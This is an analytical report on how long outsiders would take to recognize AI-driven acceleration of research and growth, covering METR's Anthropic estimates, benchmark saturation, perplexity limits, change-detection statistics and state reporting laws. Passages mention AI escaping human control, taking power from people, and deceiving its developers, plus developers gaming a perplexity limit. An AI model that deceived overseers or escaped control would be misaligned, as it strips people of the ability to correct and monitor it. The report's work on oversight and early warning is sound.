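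Anthropic also cited a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that would mean. On one reading, AI would be as valuable to the company as having staff who could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. The writer thought a gain that large very unlikely. Typing code four times faster is very different from doing everything four times faster, and a survey question can easily blur the two.

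### How much is AI speeding up one company?

In its study of Anthropic, METR tried to look at results, not just opinions. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

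Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

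METR then guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, did not explain the acceleration.

From these figures, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in November 2026 that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. A simple way to get close to their figure is to give AI 80 percent of the speed-up on a multiplying scale:

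2^0.8 = 1.74

The formula's result depends heavily on its inputs. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would put AI's part between 1.2 and 2.4. Using the figure of 1.4 for all developers would put it at 1.3, and assuming that AI accounted for only half of a doubling would put it at 1.4. The 1.7 is therefore a midpoint based on one company's benchmark scores and an informed guess about their cause.

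The estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues, who made it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 percent. They kept the model and selected the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. That is a reasonable way to update, but the resulting forecast depends on histories that were very unlikely under the model. They said they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. They could not say with confidence where the old model had gone wrong.

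In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario their group had published. By July they thought 75 percent was closer. In November they put the AI-driven speed-up of research five months ahead of the scenario. The pace estimates and the November comparison use different measures, so they could all have been right. Still, a reader who followed only the pace estimates would have expected a slower transition just as research was accelerating.

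Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's report surprised people. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, but outsiders gave this public clue little weight. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Cotra estimated how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If the two contributed equally before, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she used a range of two to three. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If those matter equally, the gain in methods is the square root of the gain in labor, so labor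 must speed up four to nine times. She raised her estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelve times. Its agreement with the calculation is encouraging, but the calculation relies on many guessed inputs, and this sort of self-report proved unreliable in METR's trial.

### When the tests run out

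Benchmarks seem to be the natural triggers for a warning, because anyone can check a score against a threshold. The best known is METR's task-length measure. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people needed. The system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the AI may finish much sooner.

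A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. Chan and colleagues reported early in 2026 that the most advanced model succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 1 hour and 10 minutes. At a 50 percent success rate, the leading horizons were already many hours long.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the estimated pace rose. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new rate at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) settled on a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. As with revisions to GDP, part of the apparent acceleration came from better measurement of existing models.

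In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model had nearly exhausted its set of tasks. It later corrected its statistical method and cut the estimate to about 12 hours. The original interval spans about four doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is about 16 months of progress, from about five months behind the 14.5-hour estimate to about 11 months ahead of it.

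METR has since published work under a headline that research-relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and its main public estimate for Anthropic in November relied on the benchmark index instead. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic also acknowledged in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate". Saturated tests make progress look slower than it is, because once a model scores 98 percent, even a much more capable successor can score only slightly higher.

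Harder tests may still be poor samples of real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's task set, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked work and four to six hours on ordinary company work. The writer, a specialist who followed the subject closely, had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be only four times longer than on METR's, and so was off by a factor of five.

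Anthropic has seen the same gap between results on its internal tests and its overall progress. In one test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed by April 2026. Four months later, Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled the pace of its research.

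By then, Lifland and colleagues had begun to forecast from coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers, rather than from task length alone. Uplift is closer to what matters, and the task-length test was nearing its limit. But the uplift figures come largely from employees' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

### Perplexity and the amount of computing

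On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that should not run out so soon. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does that:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each word that actually came next)

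perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. It was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. (Models really predict fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, which showed a marked acceleration over the past year or so. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. He also named four problems: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, a model's perplexity is a poor guide to what it can do, progress outside pretraining isn't counted, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

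On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. He argued that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to write code and solve problems. He added that developers could game it, and that a limit on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

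Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the gaming problem with the letter Z, which an extremely capable model could do without. Suppose one word in a thousand contains a Z, and a developer trains a model to give such words a probability of e^−100 instead of about e^−5. The loss rises by 95/1000, or 0.095, and perplexity by 10 percent. The model would look weaker than it is, and its users would hardly notice the change. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none.

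Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* quantifies the first of Kaplan's objections. Among open weight models, scores on the capabilities index at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best models' scores (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds at the leading companies, which Ivanov does not assume, an observer who watched only perplexity would miss about half of all progress.

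These objections are stronger against using such figures as a limit than as a warning signal. Developers have little reason to distort their figures until something depends on them, so the two published curves are decent evidence of how pretraining has gone. But the curves were published late, so outsiders learned of a year-long acceleration only when it was about a year old.

Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. This undermines the common practice among outside observers of estimating training compute from chip purchases and power use. It also makes thresholds set in operations unreliable, including the 10^26 at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply.

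Overestimating a model's training compute also leads outsiders to underestimate research progress. What a model can do depends roughly on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If outsiders think a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train when it took 10^26, they underestimate its efficiency by a factor of three and credit bigger data centers for an improvement that came from better research. Research is where AI would first speed up its own development, so the error hides what outsiders most need to see. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought that efficiency gains were a very large part of the acceleration.

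### How long companies keep models to themselves

Outsiders can test a model only once they have access to it. Companies seldom say when they first had a working version, but four cases have usable dates.

| Model | Insiders had it by | General release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| First Claude | Summer 2022 | March 2023 | 7 to 9 months |
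| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | June 2026, as a safeguarded model of the same class | 3½ months |

Selected organizations got Mythos Preview after about six weeks. The delay therefore plausibly ranges from six weeks for chosen partners to nine months for the public. The true average is probably lower than in the documented cases, because a company is more likely to explain an unusual delay than a routine one. GPT-4 is typical of those cases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before releasing it (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

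A shorter release delay can now hide as much progress as a longer one did before. If task horizons double every seven months, a six-month delay means the best unreleased model has a task horizon 1.8 times as long as the best public model's. If they double every four months, the same delay makes it 2.8 times as long.

The effect is visible in the data on Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that adding the company's recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that including unreleased models defeats the argument, which could be made from released models alone, that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace.

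The delay could also grow. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. The common reasons they gave were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce computing power for research. Researchers who expected public release pointed to the companies' need for revenue. Of the 20 who took a clear position on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half said the models would stay internal and a fifth said they would be public. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the exact shares mean little. But eleven of the interviewees were current or former employees of the leading companies, who know how such decisions are made.

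### Has a threshold already been crossed?

The argument over Anthropic's own threshold began before METR's report came out. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

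In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report did not learn this until November.

Nobody involved was obviously wrong, because an estimate of 1.97 with an uncertainty of several tenths on either side can't show whether the true figure is above or below two. A company's report therefore depends on the burden of proof. A company that must act only when it is sure it has crossed the threshold will report that it hasn't, while one that must act unless it can rule out a crossing will report that it may have. Cotra considers the threshold met under wording that counts progress the company only expects.

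Claims that general AI has arrived are older and harder to settle. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that existing chatbots were already artificial general intelligence, because they could handle many subjects and tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for. Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar case in *Nature* in February 2026, arguing that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human would qualify.

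Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. They defined AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, scored ten cognitive abilities, and gave GPT-5 57 percent. It scored poorly on long-term memory, for instance, because it could not keep learning from experience. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not dispute that the systems had serious flaws, but they considered generality enough, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues required competence in all the abilities. Better measurements of the same models would therefore not have settled the disagreement.

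## Estimating how long an AI transition would go unrecognized

Even observers who agree on a definition and trust their data have to wait until they have enough data to rule out chance. Statisticians in a field called quickest change detection have worked out how short that wait can be. The field grew out of factory inspection, where inspectors want to notice quickly when a machine drifts out of adjustment, without stopping the line for every slightly odd part.

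### The running-sum test

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up evidence over time instead of judging each reading alone. Statisticians call the method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For productivity growth it looks like this:

new sum = old sum + latest growth − usual growth − half the shift sought

Suppose usual growth is 2 percent a year and the user wants to detect a rise of 3 points. Each quarter the user subtracts 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 from the growth figure and adds the remainder to the sum, resetting the sum to zero if it falls below zero. While growth is normal, the sum tends to lose 1.5 points a quarter, so it stays near zero. After a 3-point rise, it tends to gain 1.5 points a quarter. The user raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, here 8.5 points.

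In this invented example, growth rises to an average of about 5 percent from the second quarter.

| Quarter | Growth (percent, annual rate) | Growth minus 3.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 11.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the sixth quarter of faster growth. With the same settings, a single quarter of 4.9 percent growth would add 1.4 points to the sum, about a sixth of the amount needed to trigger an alarm.

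A test that uses only recent data is worse at detecting small changes than the running sum, which keeps older evidence and so eventually detects them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, for example, uses a one-year average. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points and quarters are independent, a one-year average would be at least 2.5 points above normal about 5 percent of the time by chance. After a permanent one-point rise, it would be above that threshold only about 16 percent of the time.

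### Why fewer false alarms mean a longer wait

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th reading, which is too little to see on a chart. The test detects the change 60 readings later. Halving the threshold would have shortened that delay, but it causes a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was also lucky, since the average delay at the higher threshold is more than 200 readings.

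David Siegmund's 1985 approximation gives the average wait in terms of *d*, the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation of the readings, and *T*, the average number of quarters between false alarms.

K = d²/2

(e^B − B − 1)/K = T

average wait = (e^−B + B − 1)/K

*K* is the average amount of evidence a quarter provides after the shift. *B* is the amount of evidence the user requires, with a small correction because the sum usually overshoots the threshold. The user chooses *T*, solves the second line for *B*, and substitutes it into the third.

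For a 3-point rise and a standard deviation of 3 points, *d* is 1 and *K* is 0.5. If the user accepts one false alarm in 25 years, *T* is 100 quarters, so e^B − B − 1 has to equal 50. That makes *B* about 4.01, and the average wait is

(0.02 + 4.01 − 1)/0.5 = 6 quarters

A user who accepted one false alarm every five years would wait 3.4 quarters, and one who accepted one per century would wait 8.7. A slightly longer wait makes false alarms much rarer, because the time between them grows exponentially with *B* while the wait grows roughly in proportion to *B*.

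Siegmund's formula gives a threshold of 2.84 standard deviations for this case, close to the more exact value of 2.849 listed in Bourazas's lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026). Bourazas considers the approximation quite accurate for shifts of up to about two standard deviations, or 6 points here. A 10-point jump is beyond that range. Calculated directly, the chance that it would trigger the alarm in its first quarter is about 84 percent, so the average wait would be about 1.2 quarters.

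The 3-point standard deviation for quarterly productivity growth was an assumption, but it is close to what the work of Edge and colleagues implies. They put the standard deviation of yearly growth at roughly 1.5 points, and quarterly growth is noisier because a year averages out some of the ups and downs. If quarters are independent, 1.5 points a year corresponds to 3 points a quarter when yearly growth is measured from one fourth quarter to the next, and to 3.6 when it is measured from one year's average to the next. Edge and colleagues used yearly averages, so 3.6 is probably the better number.

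| Rise in growth | Average wait, standard deviation of 3 points | Average wait, standard deviation of 3.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 23 quarters | 27 to 28 quarters |
| 1.5 points | 15 quarters | 18 quarters |
| 3 points | 6 quarters | 8 quarters |
| 10 points | 1 to 2 quarters | 1 to 2 quarters |

All of these waits assume one false alarm in 25 years.

A better test on the same figures would not shorten the wait much. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging tests by their worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, explains that the designer fixes the average time between false alarms, then minimizes the expected delay for the least favorable starting date and earlier data. Lorden proved that Page's test approaches that minimum as false alarms become rare, and later researchers proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal. To do much better, an observer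 needs different data, such as the pay and spending figures that helped Kahn and Rich's model date the 1990s acceleration within two years.

### Comparing the formula with history

For a 1.5-point shift, the formula gives a wait of 3.7 to 4.6 years. The Council of Economic Advisers took about five years to accept the full size of the 1970s slowdown, and most forecasters raised their estimates of the 1990s acceleration after four or five years. The formula is therefore about right, even though economists were not running this test and had not agreed on a tolerable rate of false alarms.

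An alarm also doesn't show how large a shift is, and economists took even longer to settle that. According to Edge and colleagues, the economist Alan Blinder put trend growth at 1.1 percent in 1997. Robert Gordon estimated 1.85 percent in 1999, 2.25 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003. By 2003, the acceleration was about eight years old and almost over.

### Why real waits are longer

The formula assumes that the observer knows the normal growth rate, but estimates of that rate depend on the period used. American productivity grew 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown 2.2 percent a year since 1947. If growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent but the observer takes 2.2 percent as normal, the one-point rise looks like 0.3 points, and the average wait to recognize it grows from 23 quarters to about 57, or more than 14 years. The opposite mistake, taking 1.5 percent as normal when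 it is 2.2, would cause a false alarm about every eight years instead of every 25.

Not knowing the size of the shift adds much less delay. A test tuned to a 3-point rise would detect a 1-point rise after about 26 quarters, compared with 23 for a test tuned to 1 point. A test tuned to a 1-point rise would detect a 3-point rise after seven quarters instead of six. But a test tuned to a 10-point jump would take more than 40 quarters to detect a 1-point rise, so a designer who is unsure of the size should tune the test to a fairly small shift.

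Revisions delay recognition mainly when they run in one direction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the difference between its first and third estimates of quarterly productivity growth had a standard deviation of 1.04 points between 2000 and 2019, and that the estimate changed sign in just under a tenth of quarters. Random errors of that size add only about one quarter to the time needed to detect a one-point rise. Errors that last for years are more serious because averaging doesn't remove them. In early 1997, the official figures for the previous two years showed no acceleration, so any test applied to them would have found none.

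The formula also treats quarters as independent. If high readings tend to follow high readings, the sum can climb without any lasting change. In an example by Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 periods to 38. To restore the original false-alarm rate, an observer has to raise the threshold and wait longer. Quarterly productivity readings are correlated, since productivity usually picks up early in a recovery, but the correlation is probably weaker than 0.5. The standard deviation of 3.6 comes from yearly figures, so it already allows for some of this correlation.

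A real shift may also build up gradually. If growth rose steadily by one point a year, a test tuned to a 3-point shift would raise an alarm after about 14 quarters, when growth was 3.5 points above normal. The lag would be three and a half years or a few months, depending on which point of the climb counts as the start.

### Adding the other delays

The table adds the delays for publication, revision and declaration to the wait for a signal. It covers three cases: a permanent one-point rise in productivity growth; explosive growth, represented by a sudden jump of 10 points; and a sharp AI-driven speedup of research at one company, where the lag is how long the public takes to recognize it, not the company's staff. Figures marked "measured" come from published records, "calculated" ones come from Siegmund's formula or the direct calculation, and "judged" ones are estimates with no direct evidence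 behind them.

| Delay | Modest rise in growth | Explosive growth | Research automation in one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 69–83 months (calculated) | 3–6 months (calculated) | Included in publication |
| Publication | 1 month (measured) | 1 month (measured) | 6–13 months (measured) |
| Revision | 3–12 months (judged) | 0–3 months (judged) | 0–3 months (judged) |
| Declaration | 3–12 months (judged) | 0–4 months (judged) | 0–6 months (judged) |
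| **Total** | **About 6 to 9 years** | **4 to 14 months** | **6 to 22 months** |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first productivity estimate within 40 days of the end of a quarter, the second about 30 days later and the third about 60 days after that. If the rise were modest, a cautious observer would wait for at least the third estimate and perhaps the next yearly update. If productivity jumped 10 points, revisions of a point or so would hardly matter.

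Nobody is responsible for declaring a change in the productivity trend, so the estimate in the declaration row relies most on judgment. The dating committee's quickest announcement of a recession took four months in total, and people could plausibly accept a sudden boom that fast. The delays can also overlap, since statisticians revise data for old quarters while data for new ones come in, so the upper ends of the ranges are somewhat too high.

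In three disclosures about research automation, the public learned of a change 6 to 13 months after it began. The delay was 13 months for Anthropic's faster benchmark progress and about a year for the acceleration in OpenAI's perplexity figures. The shortest delay was for the share of research work that Anthropic's AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, and the company published the figures in September, six months after the rise began. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this rise as evidence of how quickly automation is advancing.

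The table includes only changes that companies chose to disclose. Undisclosed changes have no measured lag, so the real average lag is probably longer than the table suggests.

### How fast could a transition run?

Recognizing an AI transition a year late matters much more if the transition takes two years than if it takes twenty. Tom Davidson built a model in which AI improves with computing power and better algorithms, and increasingly does the research itself. He estimated the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His probabilities for how long this would take assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, and he describes them as not robust.

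| Time from 20 percent to 100 percent | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The transitions in the research column take longer because they start earlier. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do 20 percent of all tasks, it would already be doing more than 20 percent of AI research. The estimates also depend heavily on how much computing full automation needs. If it needed 10^31 operations with 2020 methods instead of 10^36, the chance of an economy-wide transition in under a year would rise from 25 to 40 percent.

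On these figures, if the public noticed research automation 13 months after it started, there would be a little over a one in ten chance that AI had already gone from automating 20 percent of research tasks to automating 100 percent. A one-point rise in productivity growth takes six years or more to become statistically clear, and someone who waited for that would have roughly a two in three chance of being too late for the economy-wide transition in AI's abilities.

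A fast transition should eventually raise growth by much more than one percentage point, which would be easier to see. A reply to the forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a simple way to estimate how early the signal would appear. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output at the end, as a share of human output | Growth caused by AI during the year |
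|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 100% |

A running-sum test tuned to a 3-point shift would raise an alarm about halfway through the second year, when AI output was around 6 percent of human output. That is two and a half years before the two would be equal, which leaves time to respond even after several months of publication and argument. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the lead time would shrink to about 16 months.

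The reply gives several reasons why the real course would probably be slower, including that people and AI would complement each other and that supplying more computers would take time. But it notes that most AI systems might work on AI research, although few people do. Progress could then speed up while AI output was still tiny compared with the economy, so national statistics would miss the early stage.

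Davidson's estimates point to the same weakness. He gives a 15 percent chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, or around 3 percent of world output, when it first becomes able to take power from people. If the $3 trillion built up over three years, it would raise annual growth by about one percentage point, and an observer would need around six years to be sure of a rise that small.

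### The months after full automation

Chan, Winter and colleagues, including academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, examined what could happen once AI does all AI research. They start from a standard growth model in which better software provides more automated researchers, who improve the software further. Research usually gets harder as easy ideas run out, so progress speeds up only if the growing workforce more than makes up for that.

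The historical data they use suggest that it would. Each doubling of software quality would make progress 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) = 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and advances that take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table shows what outsiders would face depending on how long after full automation they learned of it.

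| Outsiders learn after | Pace of progress by then | Software quality by then | Time left before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 times | 3 times | 11 months |
| 13 months | 3 times | 20 times | 4 months |
| 17 months | Over 10 times | 500 times | None |

If a company fully automated its research and took as long to disclose it as Anthropic's benchmark speed-up took to become public, others would therefore have about four months to respond. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. If they take that long, a government that had prepared nothing would have too little time even if it recognized the transition immediately.

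The 17-month estimate depends on how quickly research gets harder, and there is little evidence on that. For the three fields of AI research that Chan, Winter and colleagues cite, the central estimates of the returns to research effort run from 1.2 to 1.9. Progress accelerates at any value above 1. If ideas get harder to find at about the average rate they report, progress would reach the tenfold pace in about 9 months with a value of 1.9 and in about 31 months with a value of 1.2. For two of the three fields, the uncertainty range extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

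The later steps of the calculation also look too fast, because each doubling from the fifth on takes a month and a half or less, while large training runs can take three months or more. Companies could improve an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress that would bring. The calculation also ignores shortages of computing power and data. Its inputs come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which probably made research look more productive than it was. If carried further, the calculation gives infinite progress after about 19 months, which is impossible. It is evidence that a lag of a year could matter, but not a reliable forecast of when action would become futile.

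### How far does the comparison with recessions hold?

An AI transition differs from a recession in ways that could make it faster or slower to recognize. The most obvious difference is that many people are already watching for its effects. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a free public platform that tracks AI's effects on jobs, growth and adoption. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the economy in 2030 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

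Attention can remove only the part of the lag that comes from nobody looking. Because many people are watching for an AI transition, one is unlikely to go unnoticed for fourteen years, as the steadying of American growth in 1984 did. But observers still have to wait for new quarterly figures, so the waits in the first table apply however many people are watching.

An observer who expects a change recognizes it sooner. Xie and colleagues describe a test by Albert Shiryaev that, after each reading, updates the probability that a change has already happened. Suppose growth readings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and an observer wants to be 90 percent sure that growth has risen by 3 points. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance of this needs about 14 quarters of typical data, while one who starts at 14 percent needs about eight.

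Economists in the survey gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, and most expected growth and productivity in 2030 to stay close to their historical trends.

Vague thresholds make early recognition harder. The dating committee announces the month in which a recession began, so anyone can later measure how late the announcement was. No such date exists for an AI transition. Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that an intelligence explosion, their term for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, is hard to define precisely, and they leave the definition to future work. If participants dispute the threshold, as they did with Anthropic's, the declaration delay could continue indefinitely.

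Private data lengthen the lag, and better statistics can't fix that. Public agencies publish recession data on a fixed schedule, whatever the figures show. Companies disclose research automation when they choose to, and Chan, Winter and colleagues describe companies' reporting of key indicators as incomplete and uneven. A company also has more reason to stay quiet when its lead is growing, so the most important changes could take the longest to become public.

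Excitement, by contrast, can shorten the lag. People have announced the arrival of general AI since 2023, and SmarterX, a company that works with businesses on AI, has already written that AI's gains are showing up in national indicators. If enough people keep making such claims, somebody will be right on the first day, and the shortest lag will be zero. But that doesn't help anyone deciding which claims to act on.

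The running-sum test gives a rough estimate of how often early alarms would be correct. Lasting changes in American productivity growth have come about once every 25 years since the Second World War, or somewhat more often. If an observer's threshold produced a false alarm every five years, there would be five false alarms for each real change, and only about one alarm in six would be correct. With a false alarm every 25 years, half would be correct, and with one every century, about four in five. A government that wants to act on most of the alarms it receives has to accept the longer wait that comes with a higher threshold, or find evidence that other observers don't have.

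## Designing institutions that recognize a transition sooner

When AI speeds up research inside one company, most of the lag before outsiders recognize it is the wait for the company to disclose it. Publication accounted for 6 to 13 months of an estimated total lag of 6 to 22 months, so an institution that got the figures out sooner would save more time than a better statistical test would. When national growth rises modestly, almost all of the lag is the wait for a detectable signal, which no institution can shorten by much.

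### What companies have to report

Three American states now require reports from the developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 came first (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits.

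The table lists the duties that could shorten the lag. The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entries come from three summaries: the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

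| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summarize risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Regularly |
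| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |

Neither California's law nor New York's requires companies to report a figure on research automation, and Illinois largely modeled its law on those two. A reportable incident is, roughly, a death, an injury, another catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A company whose research suddenly ran five times as fast would not have to report that as an incident.

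The summaries of internal risk come closest, but they cover only the danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, through weapons, unsupervised crime or escape from human control. A company that thought its faster research was safe could report that without mentioning the speedup. The summaries are also confidential. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, lawmakers removed these internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules. A few state officials might therefore learn of a change within months, while everyone else learned no sooner than before.

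A company's own safety framework may reveal more. California and New York require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and to explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. Both states also prohibit materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework. If a company chooses to include a threshold for research speed, as Anthropic has, these rules give it some legal force. But the rules exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably cover a company that described an estimate of 1.97 as "less than two".

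The Illinois audits are unlikely to fill the gap. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance" with the section on safety frameworks, so an auditor would check whether a company followed its own rules and could pass one whose research had tripled in speed. The company has to publish only a high-level summary, within 30 days of receiving the report. The audits also begin in 2028, a year after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers. According to the California Assembly, an early draft of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow.

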